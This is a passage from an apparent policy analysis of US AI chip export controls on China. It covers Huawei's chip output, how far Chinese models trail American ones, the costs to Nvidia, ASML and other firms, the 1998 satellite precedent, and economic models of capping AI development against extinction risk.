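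Individual sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, compared with 1.3 for a real H100 in its server. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks it ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy, but well behind in chips and cloud computing.

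### Chinese chips and their limits

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, last updated in September. Together they will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output by this measure is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the end of the estimate's range most favourable to Huawei, it reaches 6%.

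High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's production shows how much still depends on that stockpile and on smuggling:

| Huawei chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity |
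| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory. They provide over 40% of the total computing power because the older 910C has higher rated performance than the 950 series.

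Huawei's 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950 series has much less processor silicon than the 910C, probably because Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whereas many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to, and large chips are more likely to contain a defect.

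Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times the domestic supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%. These forecasts rely on other analysts' estimates of Chinese memory production, which could prove too low. But even in Epoch AI's very optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

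### What the market-share figures measure

Most press figures on chip sales in China come from the market research firm IDC. IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, of which Nvidia supplied 678,000 (34%) and Huawei 572,000 (28%), according to Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia's share for all of 2025 was 55%, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, which also cites IDC.

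IDC counts chips rather than computing power, so a weak chip counts as much as a powerful one. It also didn't say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Its figure of 678,000 is hard to reconcile with the licensing records, since none of the H200s approved for China had shipped by 11 May. The count may include weaker chips, older stock or smuggled goods.

Huawei's figure of 572,000 fits Epoch AI's forecast only if shipments rise by more than 60% in the second half of the year. They could, because Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

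Other articles put Nvidia's Chinese market share at zero or 8%. The zero is close to Nvidia's own account in its annual report, where the company describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and assumes no revenue there. The 8% is a forecast by the investment firm Bernstein for the coming years, down from 66% in 2024. Neither figure measures what Chinese companies installed in 2026.

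### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. At its average pace since late 2024, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points. The frontier moves in jumps as companies release new models, so the lag depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced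 models, put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. A percentage lead can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores on that scale rise, so this contradicts Epoch AI less directly than it seems to.

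All these comparisons use public test results. A developer can train a model to do well on familiar tests, and an average score can hide a longer or shorter lag in a particular skill, such as hacking. The comparisons also don't show what the lag would have been without controls. Epoch AI's comparison has no baseline from before the first controls because it begins in 2023.

### What Chinese developers say

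Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that computing power was the biggest constraint on his company. He said China's main disadvantage was a lack of resources rather than talent or knowledge. Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports that he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. He hoped to cut the lag to between three and six months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a lag of six to 18 months for Chinese AI as a whole.

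These reports all trace back to one leaked transcript, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai quoted and DeepSeek has not confirmed, as OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out. Still, the transcript is probably genuine, since Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated the discussions had become public.

Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to blame a shortage that money could help fix. But he was also admitting a weakness to people deciding what his company was worth. He said DeepSeek bought every chip it could find at a reasonable price, which fits his account.

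### Why a large chip shortage can mean a short lag

If better methods and bigger budgets quickly raise what the leaders can do, even a developer with far fewer chips reaches today's frontier fairly soon. Suppose the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year and training becomes three times as efficient, roughly the rates given earlier. Together these amount to twelvefold growth a year. A follower that uses the same methods, but always has 1/*k* of the leader's computing power, will trail by:

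lag in years = log *k* ÷ log 12

| Leader's advantage in computing power (*k*) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 20 times | 14 months |

Liang's figures fit this surprisingly well, since a developer with a twentieth of the computing power would trail by 14 months. But the model is crude. It assumes that the follower learns new methods immediately and that the leader's advantage stays the same, and it leaves out distillation, which could shorten the lag.

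National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses outside frontier labs. A country with a much smaller total can still gather enough chips for one large training run.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that training Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on how well it ran. The same number of Nvidia GB300s might need only five days.

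A developer can wait 49 days for one training run, but the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into a model, because researchers also try out designs and train smaller versions. A developer short of chips can try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers, and tests of the finished model don't measure either loss.

### The case that the controls hold China back

Defenders of the controls can point to China's unmet demand for chips. Smuggled chips have sold for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers on site to help, but had to go back to Nvidia.

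On this view, the lag is short because the controls had gaps. Chinese developers had chips bought before the rules tightened, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, smuggled chips and rented ones. Huawei had a stockpile of foreign memory chips. The lag should grow as these sources shrink.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's production estimates broadly support that. But the article also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That looks wrong, because a hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would be 88 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will make this year.

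A rough calculation shows how much computing power the sales ban may have kept from China. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had bought 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have received 4.6 million H100 equivalents, five times Huawei's entire production. That figure is probably too high, because Beijing might have limited imports anyway to protect its own chipmakers, but even a 4% share would have exceeded Huawei's production.

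### The case that the controls sped up substitution

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. IDC found that Huawei's shipments rose in the first half of 2026, from just over 300,000 a year earlier. CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with ByteDance, and its shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading in July 2026.

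Those customers also help improve the products. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading developers kept finding its faults, and Chinese developers with no alternative could do the same for Huawei. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, saw a historic opportunity to replace foreign chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the centre of AI development could eventually move to China.

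The best example so far is Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find the claim plausible. Only about 48 billion weights are active at a time, so the run needed roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which they estimate would have taken about 33 days. Meituan's engineers designed the model around weak chips with little memory, much as DeepSeek designed V3 around the H800's slow connections.

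But Meituan did not publish how long LongCat's training run took or how efficiently it used the chips, and LongCat scored well below the best models in outside tests. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in training, but only three to five in running a finished model. So far, Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's much more in running models than in training the best ones.

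The substitution argument also applies mainly to the ban on selling chips, because controls on manufacturing equipment and memory deny Chinese chipmakers the means to meet the extra demand. Foreign developers can copy any efficient method that Chinese developers publish, so scarcity may have made Chinese researchers more inventive without improving China's relative position.

Both arguments can be right over different periods. In 2026 China almost certainly has less computing power than it would have had without the controls, because Huawei's total chip output is small compared with what Nvidia could have sold there. By the 2030s a Chinese chip industry that grew up under the controls might supply more computing power than imports would have, but nobody has good evidence about that yet.

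### What would help settle the dispute

The next two years should be a better test of the controls than the past four, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory chips is running out just as the United States restricts renting compute.

| Evidence to look for | If the controls hold China back | If China has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between the best American and Chinese models | Grows as the leaks close | Stays about the same or shrinks |
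| Price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China | Stays high or rises | Falls as buyers switch to Huawei |
| Chips that Chinese developers choose for their largest training runs | Nvidia's, whenever they can get them | Huawei's, even when Nvidia's are available |
| Chinese developers with many rented chips abroad | Produce better models than rivals at home | Have no clear advantage |

No single result would be conclusive. Chinese developers could fall further behind because American companies spend more, even if the controls have no further effect. Developers' choice of chips is also an unreliable measure, since Beijing limits imports and officials may insist that a company train on Huawei chips. A large developer with access to both Huawei and American chips could provide much stronger evidence by publishing the cost and duration of comparable training runs on each.

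### Whether dangerous development has slowed anywhere

Slowing AI development in China does not slow progress on the most advanced models, because American companies build them. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

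Export controls were never likely to slow overall AI development much. Memory and packaging limit how many advanced chips the industry can make, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China usually goes to another buyer. The controls therefore change who gets computing power more than how much there is, and they may speed up American developers slightly by leaving more chips for them.

The controls may still have delayed some dangerous development in China. If they keep Chinese developers a few months further behind, those developers will take longer to match a dangerous ability that first appears in an American model. If the Chinese developers then publish their weights, the ability will also reach everyone else later. Nobody has measured that delay. Gupta and Reddie doubt that hardware limits reliably restrain weapons development, noting that Chinese companies trained strong models such as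 DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with the rules. The controls therefore didn't prevent capable models, though more chips might still have made a difference.

The shortage could also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models, since a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let others run the model instead. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang expects to keep DeepSeek's best models open. If the shortage is part of the reason, the controls are helping to spread capable models that nobody can withdraw. The connection is speculative, because Meta published its Llama models without a comparable chip shortage.

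## Counting the economic costs

A sale that Nvidia loses in China isn't always a loss to the economy. If Nvidia sells the chip to Microsoft instead of Alibaba, Nvidia earns about the same and Microsoft gains the chip that Alibaba loses, so the cost is a transfer. Other costs are delays, such as a server held up for three months by licensing. Others are permanent losses, such as the working hours spent checking who owns a customer, or the benefits of a product that no company develops. Company accounts mix these together, so the headline figures usually overstate what the controls cost the economy.

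### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the second full year of the controls. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual accounts, breaks down revenue by where each customer has its headquarters:

| Year ending in late January | Chinese customers | All customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
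| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The $5.4 billion fall in the last year is small beside the $85.4 billion rise in total revenue, but these figures don't measure AI chips sold in China. H20s brought in only about $4.7 billion of the $19.7 billion. The rest may include gaming chips, and parts for servers that manufacturers headquartered in China, such as Lenovo, sold in other countries.

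The clearest loss came in April 2025, when the government began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the next quarter. These lost sales equal about 12% of Nvidia's revenue for the two quarters.

Nvidia also recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for parts it had promised to buy. Adding that charge to the lost sales would count some of the damage twice. Suppose Nvidia has spent $4,000 making a chip that it could sell for $10,000. If a ban makes the chip worthless, Nvidia is $10,000 worse off than if it had sold the chip, and that $10,000 already includes the $4,000 write-down.

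Nvidia recovered very little of the money. Fortune (2025) reported a benefit of $180 million from sales of some H20s outside China in the following quarter. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports revenue of about $60 million under the H20 licences of August 2025.

Nvidia had still expected the controls to hurt it more than they did. According to The Energy Mag, the controls triggered an automatic cut in the top revenue target for executives' pay that year, from $190 billion to $160 billion. Nvidia's revenue was nearly $26 billion above the original target.

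By the quarter that ended in October 2026, sales to China hardly affected Nvidia's total revenue. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, of which about 2%, or $2.4 billion, came from licensed chips sold to Chinese customers. Three months earlier, it had forecast $108 billion, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, and it would have beaten that by $5.4 billion even without the Chinese sales. It expects $130 billion for the next quarter on the same assumption, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

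The November 2026 rule on rented computing power could cost Nvidia more revenue than the end of H200 sales. The Vanguard USA reported that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in early December that the new controls would not change the company's forecast of 75% growth in the year to January 2028. That forecast implies revenue of about $740 billion, so the loss Jefferies estimated would be 6% to 8% of that.

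### Whether other buyers took the chips

Kress and Jefferies can both be right if other customers replace the Chinese ones. Kress said that cloud companies that had planned to serve China were largely finding other demand, and that demand for chips still exceeded supply (The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*). Supply was also short a year earlier, in November 2025, when she told investors that cloud capacity had sold out and that customers were using all of Nvidia's installed chips, according to TrendForce.

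When a company can sell everything it makes, losing one group of customers mostly changes who gets the product. It may also lower the price, because fewer buyers are bidding. If the price falls, American cloud companies gain some of what Nvidia loses.

Nvidia can use the H20's packaging and memory capacity for chips that American customers want, but only if it has time to adjust. The April 2025 loss was real because few buyers outside China wanted the H20, and Nvidia, which sometimes has to order components more than a year ahead, could not quickly switch its H20 orders to other products.

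Jensen Huang has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. That is a fair estimate of what Chinese companies might buy, but it overstates what Nvidia loses while chips are in short supply, because Nvidia could have filled many of those orders only by turning away other customers. The figure would be closer to Nvidia's actual loss if the worldwide boom ended and Nvidia had chips it couldn't sell.

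Nvidia's executives have reason to stress to investors that the controls do little harm, and to lawmakers that they do a lot. The sales figures so far support what they tell investors.

### AMD and ASML

AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. In 2025 it recorded a charge of about $800 million for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market, and expected the controls to reduce its sales that year by $1.5 billion, or roughly 4% of its total revenue of about $34.6 billion. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold about $390 million of MI308s in China after all and reversed about $360 million of the charge, which means that much of what it had written off was only delayed.

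ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, depends more on China. Its sales there rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022, or 14% of its total, to about €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36%. The Netherlands had never allowed it to ship its most advanced machines to China, but Chinese factories bought large numbers of older ones, partly because they expected tighter rules. Some of those purchases were orders that ASML would otherwise have received later.

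ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. At ASML's 2025 level of sales, that share would be worth about €6.5 billion. The Match Act, which congressional leaders agreed in December to include in the US defence bill, would restrict the sale of more of ASML's chipmaking machines. The act's sponsors softened one provision, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China instead of being banned from servicing them.

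ASML would find it harder than Nvidia to replace its Chinese customers, because a factory in Taiwan or Arizona buying the newest machines may have little use for the older models China buys.

### American firms with blacklisted customers

Nvidia is a poor guide to the typical exporter because, unlike most companies, it has more orders than it can fill. Crosignani, Han and other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere studied a wider group in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024). They used a database of business relationships to find the American suppliers of Chinese companies that the US government had placed under export controls, then compared those suppliers with similar American firms that had no such customers.

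The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the comparison firms in the weeks after the government named their customers. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each and about $130 billion in total, which implies there were roughly 150 of them. Banks also lent them less, and their profitability and employment fell.

The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including companies the government had not named. Crosignani and colleagues found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries. Some of the damage therefore came from the suppliers' caution rather than from the legal restriction itself.

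The $130 billion is a one-time fall in market value, though it is often quoted as a yearly cost. It reflects what investors expected the suppliers to lose over all future years. Investors can be wrong, and share prices may also have reflected fear of a wider trade war. If a rival American firm picked up some of the lost business, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the national loss. The study also covers many kinds of technology, so it can't isolate the cost of restricting AI chips.

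A 2025 simulation supports the same conclusion for the chip industry as a whole. In *Decoupling Risks*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that losing the entire Chinese market would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year. It expected them to cut research spending by about $14 billion and employ about 80,000 fewer people. The actual controls are much less drastic and leave most kinds of chips on sale in China.

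In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that if the restrictions of that time stayed in place, American companies' share of world chip sales would fall from 48% to about 40% within three to five years. The US government then made the restrictions much tighter, but the American share was still about 50% in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, because demand for AI chips had grown so quickly outside China. Without that growth, the forecast might have been more accurate.

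### Whether lost sales reduce research

Opponents of the controls argue that revenue from China pays for American research, so losing part of that market will make future American chips worse. The simulation above depends heavily on this assumption. Its $14 billion cut in research is 18% of the $77 billion in lost sales, close to the share of revenue that American chip companies normally spend on research.

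Nvidia's accounts don't show that pattern. Its research spending rose from about $12.9 billion to about $18.6 billion in the year to January 2026, while its Chinese revenue fell. If it had made the $10.5 billion of H20 sales it lost that spring and spent the usual 8.6% of that revenue on research, its research spending would have been $0.9 billion, or about 5%, higher.

Nvidia probably would not have needed the money. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, more than it spent on research in the whole previous financial year. A shortage of engineers or factory capacity is more likely to hold back its research than a shortage of cash.

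The argument is stronger for smaller suppliers. The firms that Crosignani and colleagues studied found it harder to borrow as well as to sell, which may force a company to cancel a project. The argument is also stronger when a competitor gains the lost customers, as Huawei has with its growing sales in China, because the competitor can spend the revenue on its own research.

### The 1998 satellite controls

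The best-known precedent for losing an industry to export controls comes from satellites. In the mid-1990s two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets. Members of Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. A 1998 law moved commercial communications satellites onto the US munitions list, and from March 1999 exporters had to treat them much like weapons.

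The American share of the market then fell sharply, though estimates vary depending on what is counted. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, has cited a drop from 73% of the world market in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that American firms' average share had fallen from 83% before 1999 to 50%.

European manufacturers took advantage of the rules. Thales Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian company, sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. China could launch these satellites on its own cheaper rockets. In a 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed the controls for lost foreign sales of nearly $600 million a year.

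The controls were only one cause of the decline. The first series starts four years before they took effect, so some of its decline must have had other causes. Orders for commercial satellites collapsed after the telecoms crash of 2000, and Loral went bankrupt in 2003. European governments supported their manufacturers, which merged into larger companies. The market was also small, with perhaps 20 large satellites ordered in a typical year, so a few contracts could change a company's share by many percentage points. The dollar fell against the euro after 2002, however, which helped American manufacturers.

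Thales Alenia's success was also partly due to a licensing mistake. Its supposedly unrestricted satellites contained some electronic parts that the American company Aeroflex had exported without the required licences. Aeroflex agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million for its unlicensed exports, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the satellites.

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, argued in Townhall in 2026 that Congress was about to repeat the error with AI chips. He pointed out that the satellite controls were set by statute, so officials could not change them even though the Defense and State Departments had concluded that they were doing harm, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform them. That is a good argument against putting detailed chip limits into law, as the AI Overwatch Act would.

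The comparison is a weaker guide to what will happen to Nvidia. The satellite rules covered sales to almost everyone, including French and Canadian operators, and European manufacturers already offered comparable products. The chip controls fall mainly on China, and customers elsewhere have no equally good alternative to American designs. The AI Diffusion Rule, with its quotas for Poland and Israel, resembled the satellite controls more closely. So does the November 2026 licence requirement for five countries, because it applies to buyers there who have no connection with China.

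The satellite industry also shows that a country can regain a lost lead. SpaceX, an American company, now operates most of the world's working satellites. This did little to help the older manufacturers, though. SpaceX got there mainly by building satellites for its own internet service, so it didn't have to win back the foreign customers they had lost.

### Compliance costs

The Commerce Department's export bureau has estimated in past rules that filling in a licence application takes about half an hour. That excludes the customer checks that the November 2026 rule requires. That rule is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review.

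Nobody has published a reliable total for these costs. The satellite companies in the 2007 survey put their own costs at about $49 million a year, less than a tenth of the sales they said they had lost. If chip controls follow the same pattern, lost and delayed sales will cost companies much more than lawyers' fees do.

Waiting for a licence can be expensive, partly because chips become outdated. Suppose an operator in Thailand has paid for $100 million of servers and waits three months. At 8% interest, financing them costs $2 million during the wait. If the servers will be worth running for only five years after their release, the delay also uses up 5% of that time.

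Companies often stop more business than the law requires while they work out what it means. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a claim that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. A complete halt would go further than the rule, which exempts American-owned data centres. It would probably only delay sales, unless customers cancelled their orders.

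Nvidia has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a research institute in Beijing, said the committee could lead Nvidia to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge (Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in discouraging compliance, but Zhang's prediction fits Crosignani and colleagues' finding that suppliers dropped customers whom the controls didn't cover.

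A company can also face penalties in one country for obeying another's rules. Chinese competition officials reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, according to Game Industry Library. The officials said Nvidia did so by selling weakened chips in China, which it had done to comply with US rules.

Fixed costs like these burden small companies most. A cloud company with 100,000 chips can spread the cost of a compliance department across all of them, while a start-up with 500 may need much of the same record-keeping and legal advice.

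### Countries that host data centres

Malaysia has more to lose than most countries from the limit on rented computing power. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google announced investments there worth more than $10 billion in total, and ByteDance planned to invest about $2.1 billion. The exemption protects the American companies' plans but not ByteDance's.

Malaysia would lose less than the size of these investments suggests. If imported servers account for $600 million of a $1 billion data centre, most of the money goes abroad. A finished data centre also employs few people. Malaysia gains construction work, electricity sales, rent and taxes, and would lose part of those if operators cancelled their plans.

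The cost to an operator that already has its chips depends on how quickly it finds another tenant. In the earlier example, a Malaysian company rents 800 H100s to a Chinese-owned firm. At $2 an hour per chip, the lease brings in about $14 million a year. If the company can't get a licence and cuts the lease to 757 chips, it loses about $750,000 a year until someone else rents the other 43. If the Chinese-owned firm leaves because the smaller lease is useless to it, and the company needs three months to replace it, the company loses about $3.5 million.

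Kress's remark about cloud companies finding other demand suggests that many operators will lose months rather than years of rent. Operators that built a site for a single Chinese tenant, or borrowed against a long lease, are most at risk. If American companies buy these sites cheaply, they will gain part of what the hosts lose.

The licence requirement may do more lasting harm to local users. If a hospital in São Paulo gives up a project because its supplier is still waiting for a licence, its patients lose the benefits and nobody else receives them.

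### What Chinese buyers pay

The controls are meant to impose costs on Chinese buyers, so supporters will count some of the costs below as successes. They still differ in kind:

| Extra cost to a Chinese developer | Approximate size | What happens to the money or time |
|---|---|---|
| US tariff on a licensed H200 | $5,000 on a $20,000 chip, if the buyer bears all of it | Transfer to the US government |
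| Premium on smuggled servers | $50 to $100 for every $100 of the manufacturer's price | Mostly a transfer to smugglers, who spend part of it on bribes, repackaging and extra shipping |
| Electricity for less efficient Huawei chips | About $560 a year per H100 equivalent | Permanent loss |
| Slower training on Huawei chips | 49 days instead of five in the earlier comparison | Delay |

The electricity figure for Huawei's whole 2026 output is about $490 million a year. It assumes a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and uses the power consumption of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is small compared with the cost of the chips, which helps explain why Chinese companies will accept inefficient hardware when they can't get anything better.

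Developers also have to spend time rewriting software for new chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei hardware used up engineers' time as well as computing power. Any efficient methods its engineers discover in the process partly make up for this loss.

Chinese customers also lose out when a company has too few chips to offer a service or has to limit its use. This loss may be large, but it doesn't appear in any of the figures because accounts don't record the value of services that don't exist.

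### A limit on everyone

Export controls cost less than they otherwise would because chipmakers can sell the denied chips to other buyers. A worldwide cap on AI development would have no similar offset, because if no developer may train a model above a certain size, nobody gets the benefits of larger models. But a cap could reduce a danger that export controls leave in place, so policymakers have to weigh its cost against the lives it might save.

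Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built a simple model of that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, advanced AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses when to stop using AI, and afterwards keeps the level of consumption it has reached.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend. Jones starts from the amounts that Americans accept for taking small risks of death, which suggest that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Society should then continue as long as:

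growth rate > annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life

At the start, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, so the right-hand side is 1% × 6 = 6%. This is less than the 10% gain in consumption, so using AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, another 10% of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because both sides then equal 10%.

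How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Annual risk | Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same as the last | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 1% | Half the last | 4.5 | 1.57 times the starting level | 4% |
| 2% | Either | None | Unchanged | None from AI |

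In the first case, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. In the second, which many economists consider closer to how people behave, they stop before consumption doubles. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they never start, because 2% × 6 = 12%. Nobody can measure this risk precisely enough to know whether it is low enough to justify starting.

Jones also considers the possibility that AI helps cure diseases. People would then gain years of life as well as consumption, and could reasonably accept far more risk. This is the best economic argument against a long halt, since people whom new treatments might have saved would die during the delay.

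The model is used to work out when to stop AI development permanently, whereas most proposed limits would delay it. The same numbers also give a rough estimate of when a delay is worthwhile. If advanced AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, waiting one year would leave people about 7% poorer in every later year than they would otherwise have been. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points to make up for this loss. People would bear the same loss, with no lives saved, if nobody used the year to make AI safer.

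A delay would cost much less under less optimistic forecasts of AI's benefits. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. On that estimate, a one-year delay would cost less than 0.07% of output a year, and only until the economy catches up. Cutting the risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point would justify it. But AI that weak is also less likely to threaten anyone's survival. Large benefits and large dangers both depend on AI becoming very powerful, so anyone who expects one and dismisses the other needs to explain why.

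In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3%. That share of US output is now roughly $1.2 trillion. Many AI researchers believe that the danger from AI is at least as large as that from Covid, though they have far less data than the epidemiologists did.

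### How much US growth depends on AI spending

A sudden limit would also affect the US economy in the short term, because companies have been spending heavily on data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of output growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39% of growth over the first nine months of that year to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

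Much of the disagreement is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces. If an American company spends $100 on a server and $80 of that pays for imported parts, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $20. Furman's figure doesn't subtract the imports. Nvidia's accounts give an idea of the amounts involved. Customers with American headquarters bought $149.6 billion of its products in the year to January 2026, equal to about 0.5% of US GDP. Factories in Asia made most of the hardware.

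Suppose AI investment equals 2% of GDP and half of the equipment comes from abroad. If a limit halved that investment, GDP would fall by about 0.5%, or $150 billion a year, not counting any effect on share prices or on other companies' plans. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the remaining loss, because they make the chips and memory.

A cap on training would probably cut investment by less than a ban on selling chips would, because companies could keep buying chips to run existing models. But some companies are building data centres because they expect much better models, and they would cancel part of the construction if a treaty ruled those models out. Investors would also value AI companies less, which could make households that own shares spend less.

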